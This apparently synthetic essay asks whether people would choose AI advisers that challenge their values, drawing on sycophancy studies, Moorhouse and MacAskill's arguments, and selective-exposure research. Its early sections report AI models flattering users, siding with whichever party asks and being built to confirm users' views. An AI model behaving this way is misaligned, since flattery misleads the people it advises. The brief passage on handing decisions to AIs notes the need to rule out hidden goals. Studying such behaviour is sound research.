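# Whether people would seek AI advisers that challenge their values rather than confirm them

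## What it means to seek a challenge to one's values

People have long taken moral questions to friends, clergy and lawyers, and many now take them to AI systems such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. Some writers on AI hope that such systems will reason about ethics better than any human can and will improve the moral views of the people who consult them. That depends as much on the users as on the systems, because an adviser that disagrees with people can help only those who are willing to be challenged.

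Suppose a 76-year-old widow is writing her will. She has $600,000 and two grown children, both with homes and steady jobs. Her daughter worked shorter hours for six years to look after her. Her son lives abroad and visits at Christmas. She asks an AI how to divide the money and says she is inclined to leave each child half because she wants to be fair.

A *confirming adviser* supports the user's existing view, whatever its merits. It might reply that half each is a loving, even-handed choice and that she should trust her instincts. A *neutral adviser* sets out several views without supporting or opposing the user's. It might say that some parents divide equally, some repay the child who gave care, some give more to the child who has less, and some leave part of the estate to charity. A *challenging adviser* looks for faults in the user's view and gives reasons against it. It might point out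 that the daughter gave up years of pay and pension, so equal halves would leave her worse off for having helped.

Researchers have built confirming, neutral and challenging AI advisers. Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues made all three from OpenAI's GPT-4o in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026). They made the confirming version with only an instruction. The neutral version took more work because language models tend to agree with users. The model first wrote a reply with no guidance on what stance to take, and a second pass then removed any validating language. For the challenging version, the researchers added a hidden exchange to the conversation, in which a user tells the model to point out flaws and contradictions in the user's reasoning. Cheng and colleagues had earlier built a confirming adviser for personal conflicts in *Sycophantic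 AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), by telling a model to answer as someone who finds the user's actions "reasonable, justified, and morally acceptable".

### Questioning the plan and questioning the aim

The adviser makes a *challenge to means* when it argues that, given the daughter's lost pay, leaving each child half would not be fair. It does not question the widow's aim of being fair. The adviser would be making a *challenge to values* if it asked whether fairness to her own children is what matters most, given that both are comfortable and the same money could do far more for people who have almost nothing.

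One way to tell a challenge to means from a challenge to values is to check whether the criticism relies on a standard the person already accepts. A challenge to means does, so the widow can rewrite her will without changing what she wants. To accept a challenge to her values, she would have to adopt a new standard or rank her old ones differently, and her present aims may give her no reason to do so.

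It is not always clear whether an argument challenges a person's values. If the widow cares about fairness mainly because she dreads a family quarrel, then fairness is a means to avoid one, and an argument against it is about how to keep the peace. If she has given to famine relief every year for decades, the question about strangers reminds her of a value she already holds. The distinction is still worth keeping, since people may welcome one sort of challenge and resent the other. In *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), an essay for Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, Moorhouse and MacAskill observe that politicians pick advisers who broadly share their worldview and ask them how to put it into practice.

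An adviser can also persistently challenge how users pursue their aims without challenging their values. The hidden instruction that Ibrahim and colleagues used was to find flaws and contradictions in reasoning, which a model can do without addressing whether the user's aims are worth having. So when people accept or reject such an adviser in an experiment, the result mostly reflects how they feel about having their reasoning questioned and is only indirect evidence about their values.

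Forethought's *Desired behaviour for AI advising humans on important decisions* (2026), which is draft guidance, also focuses more on helping people pursue their existing aims than on challenging those aims. In one example, the head of an AI company asks whether to pause development after the safety team reports worrying behaviour. In the model answer, the AI suggests options between pausing and carrying on, warns that the belief in one's own superior safety culture is self-serving, and asks under what conditions the company would ever stop. All of this serves aims the chief executive presumably already has. A second example comes closer to challenging values. A legislative aide asks which health bills can pass and will play well with voters. The AI answers the question, then separately points out that a pandemic-preparedness bill does badly on both counts but could matter enormously.

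The same draft tells the AI to hold back if the user would find such a remark preachy. Its rule of thumb for reframing a question is to ask, "would the user thank you for this reframe, either now or in hindsight?" The answers for now and for hindsight can be opposite. The widow might be annoyed tonight and grateful in five years. An adviser that considers only users' immediate reactions will seldom challenge anyone's values.

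### Flattery by the adviser, evasion by the user

*Sycophancy* is an AI system's tendency to agree with or flatter the user when the merits do not warrant it. If the daughter had done no caring, half each might well be the right answer, and an adviser could agree with it without being sycophantic.

Researchers have defined sycophancy in different ways. *The Social Sycophancy Scale* (2026) traces the idea to Cotra, who in 2021 described sycophants as people who do whatever makes you happy in the short term. In its account, Perez and colleagues then noticed language models repeating users' preferred answers back to them, and Sharma and colleagues gave the now popular definition, a tendency to match the user's beliefs over the truth. That definition works well for arithmetic but less well for wills, where people dispute what the truth is. *When Helpfulness Becomes Sycophancy* (2026) avoids this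 problem by setting three conditions: the user has revealed a belief, preference or self-image; the model moves towards it; and in doing so the model compromises its independent judgement or a correction the user needs. Under this definition, neither warmth alone nor genuine agreement is sycophancy.

An assistant can also be tested on moral cases without an agreed answer, by letting each party to a quarrel ask it who is at fault. *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (2026) used 1,591 pairs of accounts, each describing one conflict from opposite sides, and measured how often a model cleared both narrators. An assistant that tells a widow's son he is owed half the inheritance, and then tells her daughter she is owed more than half, is siding with whoever is asking. Both people in a quarrel can be blameless, so clearing both sides once proves little, but hundreds of such cases are harder to explain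 that way.

Users can undermine the exchange on their own. *Selective exposure* is choosing information and sources that fit what one already believes, as the widow does if she returns to the assistant that agreed with her last week. *Motivated reasoning* is reasoning steered by the conclusion one wants to reach, as when she looks for flaws in the point about lost pay but examines every argument for equal halves much less closely. *Rationalization* is producing reasons for a view or act that one settled on other grounds. Perhaps she chose equal halves because her son has a temper, and only afterwards argued that it was fair. A capable AI makes rationalization easier because it will write the reasons for her.

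*Moral deference* is a different risk. She does change her view, but only because the adviser holds the new one, without understanding the reasons for it. Her will may be better as a result, but she could not defend it to her son, and she would be no wiser about the next decision.

### Four steps, and how many people get through them

For an AI adviser to improve someone's values in this way, the person must ask for advice, choose an adviser that will challenge them, change their mind for good reasons, and then act on the new view, which for the widow means ringing the lawyer.

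*Human Purpose in Peril* (Rainie and Anderson, 2026) reports that 65% of US adults had used a large language model, the kind of AI behind ChatGPT, in the past week, up from 52% in early 2025. Fewer use AI for personal matters. *The Rise of AI Companions* (2026), a survey by Elon University's Imagining the Digital Future Center, found that 27% of American adults who use the internet had used AI for social, emotional or personal purposes in the previous six months. Of that group, 53% said they turn to it for advice on handling difficult situations with other people. That is about one adult internet user in seven. Such requests make up only roughly 6% of conversations with Anthropic's assistant, according to the company's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026). It's possible that hardly any of these people asked whether their values were right, just as the widow asked how to split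 the money and not whether her values were right.

Once people have heard an AI's advice, they seem willing to use it. *Tailored to you* (2026) cites two experiments on this. Luettgau and colleagues found that people reported following an AI's advice on health, careers and relationships after 20-minute conversations. Landes and colleagues varied how well an AI justified its moral advice, and found that few people adopted the advice when it was badly justified.

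Losses at each step multiply. The following numbers are invented, purely to show the arithmetic. Take 1,000 people who face a decision like the widow's and whose present values are mistaken in some way. Suppose that 60% ask an AI, that 50% of those who ask choose a challenging adviser, that 40% of those who choose one change their minds for good reasons, and that 50% of those who change their minds act:

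0.6 × 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.06

The group of 1,000 people shrinks to 600, then 300, then 120, then 60. At least 40% of people pass each step, yet 94% of the original group never reach the end. For half the group to reach it, all four rates would have to be about 84%.

Each rate applies only to the people who got through the step before, and it may not hold for anyone else. The 300 who picked a challenging adviser are probably more open-minded than the 300 who didn't. Suppose a company made challenge the default for all 600 who ask. The other 300 would hear the same arguments with less patience, and perhaps 10% of them would change their minds instead of 40%. That would add 30 people to the 120 who already change their minds. If half of those 150 act, the number who act rises from 60 to 75. Applying the 40% rate to all 600 would have predicted 120. Likewise, a persuasion rate from an experiment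 that assigned advisers at random may not hold for people who pick their own.

There is more reason for hope when we consider that people make many decisions. If each decision gave a person an independent 6% chance of changing and acting, 46% of people would have done so at least once after ten decisions. But the chances are surely not independent. If the same people fail to ask every time, or go back to the same flatterer, few more people will have changed and acted after ten decisions than after one. The calculation also leaves out anyone whom the 60 go on to persuade, which could matter a good deal if one of them is a judge or a popular preacher.

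### When a changed mind is a better one

The invented example assumes that the people's values were mistaken and that those who changed them did so for good reasons, but neither is guaranteed in real cases. A persuasive adviser could convince the widow that her daughter's care deserves no recognition because it is freely given, or talk her into leaving everything to a crank. The advice also hasn't necessarily failed if she keeps her view, since she might hear the best case against equal halves and rightly reject it. Moorhouse and MacAskill, in their Forethought essay, raise a similar doubt about whole societies. Prevailing values have moved over the centuries towards the ones people hold now, but people naturally approve of that change because it shaped their values.

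What counts as improvement depends partly on whether there are moral facts. *Moral realists* think there are, and that these facts hold regardless of what anyone believes. If they are right, the widow improves when her values move closer to the truth, even if she and her family dislike the result. But nobody can check her new view against the facts except through more moral argument.

Suppose instead that there are no such facts. The simplest position then is that one outcome is better than another for a person if and only if that person prefers it. On this view, challenging the widow's choice of means can help her get what she wants, but challenging her basic values cannot improve them, because her present preferences are the only measure. A less strict version appeals to an idealised self, the widow as she would be if she knew the relevant facts, had noticed her inconsistencies and had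 had time to think. Her values improve when they move closer to the ones this idealised self would endorse.

Moorhouse and MacAskill point out that judging whether values have become "better" requires deciding how much weight to give first intuitions against a simpler theory, which arguments count as persuasive, and how far reflection may move from its starting point. *Open-ended reflection* may overturn any starting belief. *Constrained reflection* holds some beliefs fixed, as when the widow will rethink anything except that her children come first. If there are moral facts and that belief is false, her constraint prevents her from correcting it. If the only standard is what she would endorse on reflection, and she endorses the constraint, it is hard to say what mistake she is making. In that case, her son and daughter could each reflect carefully, improve by their own standards, and disagree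 more than they did at the start.

Some checks make sense whether or not there are moral facts. We can ask whether she changed her mind because of something true, whether she would accept the same principle if she were the son, whether her new view survives the best reply to it, and whether she still holds it a year later, after talking to a different adviser. An experimenter can test most of this without knowing what she ought to put in her will. But these checks are better at catching bad reasons than bad values, and a sufficiently consistent bigot could pass them all.

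## The argument that most people would not want their values questioned

In their Forethought essay, Moorhouse and MacAskill doubt that most people would let even a superintelligent adviser change their values. They come to this from a larger question, which is whether humanity, once AI far surpasses human ability, will create something close to the best future it could. They think the best futures are a narrow target that people are unlikely to hit without aiming at it. Excellent advice could help people aim, but they would have to want that sort of help, and Moorhouse and MacAskill think most people don't. Their argument has five steps:

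1. Very capable AI could settle factual disputes, and could point out errors of reasoning that people would recognise as errors once they saw them.
2. Some moral disagreement would remain, because people start from different values and have different ideas about how to reflect.
3. On what remains, advice changes a person's aims only if that person wants to do whatever is in fact best.
4. Most people do not want that. They like a number of particular things, their own power included, and want more of them.
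5. So most people would use the advice to pursue the values they already have.

Moorhouse and MacAskill begin by conceding that much apparent moral disagreement is really about facts. For example, two people may disagree about legalising euthanasia only because they expect different consequences. If most moral mistakes came from factual errors, AI could correct most of them even in people who don't want to question their values.

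Moorhouse and MacAskill answer that present agreement about values is shallow. Nearly everyone favours health, wealth and autonomy because they are useful for almost any goal, but people may disagree more once technology lets them pursue their ultimate goals directly. Similarly, two people who set out from the same spot are still close together after ten metres but may be far apart after 100 miles. This argument concerns the distant future, whereas people now ask about things like wills and careers, where a good share of what an adviser could correct might be factual mistakes and other plain errors.

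### Wanting whatever is best

Philosophers say that a person wants the good *de dicto* when she wants to do whatever is in fact best, and so is ready to change her aims when she learns what that is. She wants the good *de re* when she wants particular things that she believes to be good. In Moorhouse and MacAskill's example, Alice might help the poor, fight racism or support a friend, believing this is the best thing to do. If she would carry on after learning that something else was better, she wants the good only *de re*. If she would switch, she wants it at least partly *de dicto*, and has a motive to find out what is best before anyone tells her.

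A footnote to the Forethought essay draws the same distinction with Bob, who asks to speak to the manager. If Bob has a complaint, he wants to speak to whoever holds the job, and he will find out who that is. If he only wants to see a friend who happens to be the manager, he doesn't care who holds the job.

Are most people like the Bob who wants his friend? Lerner (2018) writes in *The Puzzle of Pure Moral Motivation* that many people care about doing the right thing simply because it is right. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Motivation*, it is also common experience that people who become convinced that one act is wrong and another right ordinarily lose their motive for the first and gain one for the second. A natural explanation is that they want to do what is right as such.

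But that pattern concerns people who are already convinced, and a person can follow her conscience without ever inviting anyone to question it. The new motive may also be too weak to matter. Matthew Adelstein, who blogs as Bentham's Bulldog, observes in *We Should Hand Off To Morally Reflective AIs* (2026) that people who conclude that eating meat is wrong, or that they should give away most of their money, rarely change what they do.

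Philosophers often disapprove of wanting the good de dicto, and some call it "fetishistic", as noted in the Forethought footnotes. The footnotes cite Bernard Williams, who imagined a man who can rescue only one of several people in danger, one of whom is his wife. Williams thought the man would have "one thought too many" if he saved her because she is his wife and because morality permits it in such situations.

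Aboodi (2016), in *One Thought Too Few*, replies that people need this motive when they are rightly unsure of their basic values and it matters that they settle the question. The widow may be in that position. She loves both her children, but she can't tell from that love whether fairness to them matters more than the needs of strangers. If Aboodi is right, people who already have doubts are the most likely to benefit from a challenging adviser, and someone with no doubts may see no reason to consult one.

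Even so, it is too strong to say that advice changes aims only in people who want the good de dicto. Moorhouse and MacAskill allow in a footnote that, if strong forms of moral realism are true, people might acquire this desire by reflecting. People also pick up new concerns without it. A man who loves his dog may read about the lives of pigs and begin to care about them, even if he has never wondered what is best overall. An adviser could change many people in this way if they were willing to listen. The same method could just as easily give them worse values, because it works by making something vivid, whether or not it is important.

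### Refusing to listen and refusing to obey

Moorhouse and MacAskill state their claim about most people as a suspicion and support it mainly with examples. Their examples mix two kinds of reluctance. A person may refuse to hear a challenge to their values, or may hear it out and then refuse to do what it recommends. Someone who refuses to listen will never choose a challenging adviser, but someone who listens and then rejects the advice has used one, and may have been right to reject it.

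Politicians who hire like-minded advisers come closest to refusing to listen, but they may have reasons other than disliking challenge. Voters elected them on a programme, and an adviser who opposes it might leak information or delay the work. Ministers can also hire only a few staff, and they have little need to use one of those positions on someone who questions their values when newspapers already do. An AI adviser is cheap and doesn't take up a staff position, so if politicians also declined to consult a challenging one in private, that would be much better evidence for Moorhouse and MacAskill's view than their choice of staff.

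The politicians do want constrained reflection, in which one belief stays fixed. Moorhouse and MacAskill think many people might want the same, with environmentalism, a religion or an overwhelming concern for human beings as the fixed belief. Moorhouse describes a principled version in *Better Futures Discussion Thread*, an online question-and-answer session. People with what he calls a "humanity forever" view think that a great future must be recognisably human in its values. A future run by AI successors might seem empty to them even if those successors had done a lot of moral reflection. People with this view can still tolerate severe criticism of everything except the fixed belief. How much that belief limits their reflection depends on how much follows from it. A widow whose fixed belief is that her children come first can still correct an unfair split of her money between them, but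 she will never consider leaving it to strangers.

In the birthday gift example, Moorhouse and MacAskill ask whether you would go along with your reflective self. You want to buy your partner a present, but you strongly suspect that after countless years of earnest reflection you would spend the money differently, perhaps because you could no longer justify giving your partner's interests special importance. You would not have learned any new fact about the gift, such as that it would make your partner worse off.

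Most people would probably buy the present, but this doesn't show that they would avoid having their values questioned. The challenge is already part of the example, and some of them would happily argue about impartial ethics. The example also requires moral deference, which people can be wary of even if they care about ethics. Many philosophers also think that partners have a special claim on us, and if they are right, the reflective self is mistaken.

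Moorhouse and MacAskill also ask the reader to imagine explaining the importance of online privacy to a Sumerian priest in 2500 BCE. The priest might be eager to learn and still fail to follow, so the obstacle here is different from either sort of unwillingness. An argument might persuade you after millions of years of thought with a much better mind, yet have no effect on you today unless you already strongly preferred to defer to your reflective self.

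How discouraging this is depends on how large the gap is and how much time there is to explain. A priest who kept the temple's stores under seal could probably follow an explanation that began with who is allowed to look at what. A patient tutor with twenty years could get further. Moorhouse and MacAskill admit that the situation is less clear when the reflective self has time to explain its reasons, though they still expect people will often be unmoved.

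They suspect that most people today would take one of three attitudes to reflection on what is good. Some would find the idea confusing or senseless, some would expect their views to survive it, and some would see their idealised self as alien and not want to become it. People who find the idea senseless won't ask for a challenge to their values. People who are sure of their views may welcome one, because they expect to win the argument. People who find their idealised self alien might listen with interest but choose not to follow the advice.

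### Whether a wiser self has any authority

Moorhouse and MacAskill cite the philosopher Joe Carlsmith for the idea of the alien self. In his essay *On the limits of idealized values* (2021), Carlsmith examines the view that what is valuable for a person is whatever their idealised self would value, and asks which process of idealisation to trust.

Carlsmith calls the product of one such process Galaxy Joe, a version of himself with a brain the size of a galaxy. Galaxy Joe shows him an ideal world in which light bounces between tiny mirrored machines, computing something no human can understand. Carlsmith is drawn to a world of happy puppies instead, and Galaxy Joe tells him this would be a terrible mistake. Carlsmith would agree if he went through the process himself, but that gives him little reason to trust it, because a brainwashed person would also agree with the results of the brainwashing.

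Another of his examples is a novel that contains no falsehoods and regularly turns its readers into egoists. An altruist who hears about it has to decide whether reading it would be an education or a kind of brainwashing, but would call it an education after reading it.

Carlsmith looks for a rule that separates the good processes from the bad and finds a problem with each candidate. Giving people full information may not be enough, since they could end up with different values depending on the order in which they learned things. The rule could be to use the process a person favours now, but people may be torn or wrong about how to reflect. Using the process they would favour after reflecting is circular, because very different processes could each lead people to approve of the one they went through.

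Carlsmith ends up treating idealised selves as possible advisers with no final authority. The person has to choose which of them to trust, and Carlsmith trusts them less the less they resemble him. He would listen closely to an imagined ghost of himself that can travel anywhere and see what his actions do to other people, but is not much cleverer than he is. He becomes less confident in the ghost's values as he imagines it building whole civilisations and becoming incomprehensible.

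If Carlsmith is right, people can refuse to obey a vastly wiser version of themselves and still care a great deal about doing right. So Moorhouse and MacAskill can't count every such refusal as evidence that people do not want the good de dicto. People might also accept more from an adviser that stays only a little wiser than they are and gives reasons they can check.

### If there are moral facts, and if there are none

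Moorhouse and MacAskill also argue from theories of what morality is. They think that if there are moral facts, the correct moral view would probably strike most people as very weird, and what it requires might be far from what people already want to do.

Philosophers disagree about whether moral beliefs motivate people by themselves. *Internalists* hold that they do, so anyone who believes stealing is wrong is, other things being equal, more averse to stealing. If internalists are right, people who like their present aims have a reason not to learn anything that would change them. Moorhouse and MacAskill suggest that this may be why people dislike lectures about their duty to give to charity. *Externalists* hold that someone can sincerely believe stealing is wrong and be no more averse to it. On this view, people may learn the moral truth and not act on it, like someone who accepts that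 they ought to donate but doesn't.

People have a motive to avoid a challenging adviser only if internalism is true and they can guess roughly what the adviser will conclude. They can avoid the charity lecture because they know what it will say. They can't selectively avoid an argument they have never imagined, though they can avoid ethics altogether. Psychologists have tested whether people avoid moral information.

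Both sides may be describing real beliefs of different kinds. *In the Thick of Moral Motivation* treats the dispute as a false dichotomy and distinguishes thin beliefs, which roughly are those a person merely takes to be true, from thick beliefs, which the person has also taken to heart. An adviser might then find it easy to produce thin moral beliefs. The widow could agree that strangers need the money more in the same way that she agrees Saturn has rings. Clarke-Doane (2026), in *Comments on Williamson's Good as Usual*, goes further and argues that even knowing what we ought to do does not settle what to do.

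Now suppose there are no moral facts. The best anyone can do may then be to follow the values they would hold after reflecting in the way they favour, and Moorhouse and MacAskill see little reason to expect different people to arrive at the same ones. Even two people who both came to think that only pleasure matters could disagree about what pleasure is and which experiences have most of it. In a footnote to the essay, they model reflection as a random walk on a flat surface, with everyone starting from the same point. After a time *t*,

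expected distance from the start ∝ √*t*

expected distance between two people = √2 × expected distance from the start

In the model, people who reflect 100 times as long end up, on average, ten times as far apart. This illustrates divergence but can't be evidence for it, because the model assumes that each person wanders independently and that no argument draws them together. Even a weak, steady pull towards a common point would eventually stop the average distance from growing.

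Whether anything could supply that pull without moral facts depends partly on whether reason can criticise a person's most basic desires. In *Rethinking the Moral Problem*, Smith (2024) rejects the answer he gave thirty years earlier, but thinks he can find a more promising one by considering what it is to be an agent.

Divergence matters a lot to Moorhouse and MacAskill because they want to know whether a whole society would settle on the same values. It matters less to whether people would seek a challenge, since two people can each get what they want from challenging advisers even if their values end up further apart.

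### Reasons for more optimism

Moorhouse and MacAskill quote the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who speculates in *Superintelligence* that humanity makes slow progress in philosophy because the human brain is unsuited to it. Our most celebrated philosophers may be like dogs walking on their hind legs, barely able to do philosophy at all. If so, people's long record of dismissing moral arguments is weak evidence of how they would respond to much better ones, and they might be more persuadable than they seem. But they would have to hear those better arguments first, and Bostrom's point gives no reason to expect that more people would ask for them.

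A surprising number of people who read drafts of the essay summarized in *Will morally motivated actors steer us towards a near-best future?* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025) thought even a global dictator would have a good chance of bringing about a mostly great future. They expected the dictator to work out what is valuable, come to want it and largely succeed. According to the summary, some who hold this view don't believe in moral facts. But this scenario depends on the dictator wanting to be challenged, and the people around a dictator have strong reasons to be agreeable.

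The behaviour of billionaires gives little support to the optimistic argument that people grow more generous once they have everything they want for themselves. Moorhouse and MacAskill put the world's billionaire wealth at about $16 trillion, which would yield $800 billion a year at a 5% real return, and billionaires' giving at about $50 billion a year, or roughly 6% of that income. They add in footnotes that billionaires probably reinvest most of their income, and that giving may make up 20–50% of what they spend. Neither figure is evidence of whether the donors want the good de dicto, since a billionaire can give a fortune to a favourite opera house without asking what would do the most good.

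In a reply to the summary, forum user OscarD argues that it may not matter if most people never seek the good, because a minority who do could gradually influence everyone else over many generations. Moorhouse answers that this works if the better views are also more persuasive, and that bad views may spread more easily even among people who reason very well. OscarD replies that a few people pursuing the truth would still push views in the right direction, unless being true makes ideas less catchy. This seems to be the most promising of the optimists' arguments, because it requires only a few people to want their values challenged. But their influence would take time to spread, so it wouldn't help with decisions that people must make before then.

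*Thoughts on William MacAskill's Better Futures* points out that MacAskill's essay assumes people reach correct moral views by reflecting, if they reach them at all. Perhaps people instead have a moral sense that is closer to perception than to argument. Their lack of interest in reflection would then matter less, but so would AI advice, since an AI might lack that sense.

Bentham's Bulldog doubts that many people believe in moral facts without caring what they are, and thinks most people who are indifferent to moral facts don't believe in them. But in the same essay, Bentham's Bulldog writes that people have little abstract moral motivation and show little desire to follow strange moral truths. The two claims are consistent only if people care about moral facts in principle but do little about them in practice, which is close to what Moorhouse and MacAskill think.

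### Letting AIs decide

Bentham's Bulldog concludes that advice is not enough and that humanity should eventually let AIs make most high-stakes decisions. These AIs would reflect on ethics and revise their values in response to good arguments. If there are moral facts, the AIs would act on them. If there aren't, they would seek a compromise between the values people would hold on reflection. Before any handoff, Bentham's Bulldog wants strong evidence that the AIs are not secretly pursuing other goals, are good at philosophy, are far more intelligent than people, and have proved themselves on smaller decisions, such as running a company. Until then, humans would decide in consultation with AI.

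The argument against only consulting AIs is that people accept the moral corrections they mind least, so the errors that remain are the ones they most oppose correcting. If an AI advised drastic action to reduce the suffering of wild animals, Bentham's Bulldog expects that people would ignore it. Giving humans a veto over a wiser AI would be like letting a beginner overrule the chess champion Magnus Carlsen. Handing decisions to the AI would avoid this problem, because a decision could be good even if hardly anyone had been willing to have their own values questioned. But this wouldn't require anyone's values to improve, so the widow might live in a much better-run world and still never ask whether her will is right.

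People would still have to agree to let AIs decide the future, and Bentham's Bulldog suggests several reasons why they might. We already leave the future to later generations whose values will differ from ours. A chief executive may hand over to a more competent successor despite some differences in values. Rival groups might each accept the AI's judgement because each expects to be proved right. Humans could also keep the solar system and let AIs decide what happens in the rest of space.

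Some of these reasons are weak. Groups that accept the AI because they expect it to agree with them want an adviser that confirms their values, and most of them will be disappointed. A Forethought podcast with Adelstein and Moorhouse discusses elected AI representatives as one form of handoff, but voters could pick the AI candidate that shares their values, much as politicians pick their staff. The offer to leave humans the solar system is a stronger reason, because people would give up control only over places that few of them care about. But because they would keep control close to home, their values would go unchallenged there.

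The proposal also depends on AIs being good at moral philosophy. In *Dialogue*, an online exchange about whether goodness is a natural concept that AI could discover, the researcher known as Davidad argues that leading models already understand what it means to be good and no longer merely mirror human values. Bentham's Bulldog, in *Can AI do philosophy?*, is also hopeful, but says the biggest difficulty is that answers to philosophical questions generally can't be verified. People who dislike an AI's conclusions could therefore always say, sometimes correctly, that its philosophy is bad.

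That makes it hard to decide whether people should be able to take power back. Bentham's Bulldog would ideally make an early handoff reversible through a legal process similar to a constitutional convention. But people who would ignore an AI's advice about wild animals might well use that process the first time the AI acted on that advice. The handoff would then still depend on their willingness to have their values challenged. Without such a process, though, they could not correct an AI whose moral reasoning had gone wrong.

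## Why people prefer sources that agree with them

Since the 1950s, psychologists have offered people a choice between material that supports their views and material that opposes them, to test how willing they are to have those views challenged. Most of these studies predate AI advisers and concern politics more than private life, but they show how often people will listen to the other side and when they become more willing.

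### Festinger's theory

The American psychologist Leon Festinger published *A Theory of Cognitive Dissonance* in 1957. *Cognitive dissonance* is the discomfort people feel when their beliefs clash with each other or with what they do. A smoker who reads that cigarettes cause cancer can relieve this discomfort by quitting, finding fault with the research, or not reading about cancer again. Festinger predicted that once people commit to a view or a decision, they look for information that supports it and neglect the rest.

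Hart, Albarracín and colleagues (2009), in *Feeling Validated Versus Being Correct*, describe the usual test. Participants state an opinion or make a decision, then choose what to read from a list of titles, half of which support their position. In an early version from 1961, mothers said whether genes or environment matter more to a child's development, then chose a speech to hear, and most chose the one that agreed with them. But Freedman and Sears reviewed the experiments in 1965 and found as many that contradicted Festinger as supported him. In their view, people mostly hear information they agree with in daily life because that is what surrounds them. If all the widow's friends left their children equal shares, she will hear a lot in favour of equal shares without looking for it.

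Festinger's theory has lost some of its standing. In *When Prophecy Fails* (1956), he and two colleagues reported that members of a UFO cult began seeking converts after the flood they had predicted failed to arrive. Kelly (2025) disputes that account using archival records. In another classic test, people argue for something they oppose, and researchers check whether those who felt free to refuse move toward that position more than those who didn't. *A Multilab Replication of the Induced-Compliance Paradigm of Cognitive Dissonance* (Vaidis, Sleegers and van Leeuwen, 2024) reports that the expected effect of free choice did not appear across 39 laboratories and nearly 4,900 people.

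These failures concern how people change their minds after acting, and provide little evidence about which sources they choose. People could prefer sources that agree with them even if Festinger was wrong about why.

### How strong the preference is

Hart and colleagues combined 91 studies with just under 8,000 participants. They measured the preference as *d*, the gap between people's average interest in agreeable and in opposing material, divided by the standard deviation. A positive *d* means that people favour agreement. When people have to pick one or the other, *d* converts roughly into a share:

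share choosing the agreeable source = 1 / (1 + e^(−1.81*d*))

The average *d* was 0.36, so about 66 people in 100 would choose the agreeable source and 34 the opposing one. It varied a good deal with the circumstances:

| Circumstances | *d* | Agreeable choices per 100 |
|---|---|---|
| All studies | 0.36 | 66 |
| Issue tied to lasting values | 0.51 | 72 |
| Issue not tied to lasting values | 0.24 | 61 |
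| Low confidence in one's own view | 0.45 | 69 |
| High confidence in one's own view | 0.23 | 60 |
| Opposing information more useful | −0.39 | 33 |

For advice about values, the *d* of 0.51 found for issues such as abortion, euthanasia and how to raise children is probably a better guide than the average. Even on those issues, more than a quarter of people would choose the opposing source. But an article against someone's position on such an issue may challenge only the means they favor, not their values, as when it argues that the death penalty fails to deter murder. The average may also be too low for the general public, because most of the samples were of students, and the few samples of other or mixed adults showed a stronger preference, with a *d* of 0.66.

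Hart and colleagues found that people who were unsure of their view kept more closely to sources that supported it, which suggests that doubt may not lead people to seek a challenging adviser. However, they also counted people as low in confidence if they were anxious, were in a bad mood or had just heard that their judgement was poor. Someone calmly wondering whether she has her priorities right might behave differently.

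The preference reversed when the opposing information was more useful, such as when participants were about to debate the issue and needed to know the other side's arguments. Only 11 of the 300 groups were in this position. In an interview with the University of Illinois News Bureau, Albarracín gives two everyday examples: people have a house inspected even if they love it, and may get a second opinion before an operation even if they like the surgeon.

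A debater who wants to win and a buyer who wants a sound house both welcome challenges to how they pursue those goals. A challenge to their values would be useful in this way only if they wanted whatever is actually good, even if it differs from what they now value. Study participants' preference for agreement was no weaker when the outcome could affect them personally.

### Paying to avoid the other side

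In September 2015, shortly after the US Supreme Court legalised same-sex marriage nationwide, Frimer, Skitka and Motyl tested whether people would accept a smaller prize to avoid reading opposing views (*Liberals and conservatives are similarly motivated to avoid exposure to one another's opinions*, 2017). They entered 202 Americans in a draw for $10 and asked them to read eight statements against their own position on same-sex marriage. Participants could read eight statements supporting their position instead, but the prize would then be $7.

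Of the 202 people, 127 (63%) took the smaller prize. Supporters and opponents of same-sex marriage did so at almost the same rate, 64% and 61%. In a second sample of 245 people, 62% took the smaller prize.

The price was lower than it looks, because participants gave up $3 of a prize they only had a chance of winning. Frimer and colleagues didn't tell them the odds, but if there was one prize for all 202 people, the average cost was about a cent and a half each. Participants also couldn't choose to read something neutral, so some may have given up the money for an easy read rather than to avoid their opponents' views. *Avoiding Dissonant Information* (Çıbık, 2022) reports experiments on abortion with a much higher price, in which 43% of the American participants were still willing to give up 44% of their money to avoid information that went against their beliefs.

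In later studies, Frimer and colleagues asked people to rate their interest in hearing from each side on a scale from −100 to 100. American voters were about as interested in hearing from the other party's supporters as in taking out the trash, and more interested in it than in having a tooth pulled. In Canada, supporters of the left-wing New Democrats and of the Conservatives were both more interested than undecided voters in hearing from their own side, but only the New Democrats were less interested than undecided voters in hearing from the other side.

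So people prefer sources that agree with them partly because they like agreement, which they can do without dreading disagreement. Most users could choose an AI adviser that confirms their values even if hardly anyone minded one that challenges them.

### What people expect to feel

People who avoid opposing political views are partly acting on a bad prediction. *Selective Exposure Partly Relies on Faulty Affective Forecasts* (Dorison, Minson and Rogers, 2019) reports five studies with 2,455 people in all. Clinton voters predicted how bad they would feel watching Donald Trump's inaugural address, or reading statements by people who had voted for him. Democrats and Republicans did the same for speeches by the other party's senators. In every case they expected to feel worse than they did, because they underestimated how much they would agree with. When Dorison and colleagues corrected these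 forecasts, selective exposure fell by 24–34%.

This is encouraging because a short trial of a challenging adviser might correct the same mistake. But most of the preference remained after the correction. Such an adviser may also offer less of the pleasant surprise that Dorison and colleagues found, because it goes straight to the disagreement, while a senator's speech contains plenty that nearly everyone accepts.

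An AI adviser also differs from a speech because the user can answer back. Buder (2023) argues in *Online interaction turns the congeniality bias into an uncongeniality bias* that people favour content they agree with when they can only read, but choose content they disagree with when they can reply, because they want to change the other person's mind. PsyPost's *The confrontation effect revealed* describes a similar finding by Mochon and Schwartz that people were more likely to comment on tweets that contradicted their views on COVID-19 vaccines, but less likely to follow the people who posted them. Many users might therefore enjoy arguing with a challenging chatbot but take their next question to a different one.

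### What people actually read

In daily life, liberals and conservatives seem to differ less in the news they read than these experiments would suggest. *Media Measurement Matters*, by Wittenberg, Baum and colleagues, reviews studies that used software to record which websites people visit, and finds that the news diets of Americans on the left and right overlap a great deal. People often visit sites that share their politics, but they also regularly visit mainstream, centrist and even opposing ones. Tracking studies in Israel, Germany and Spain found much the same. Tyler, Grimmer and Iyengar (2022), however, disagree with the American findings.

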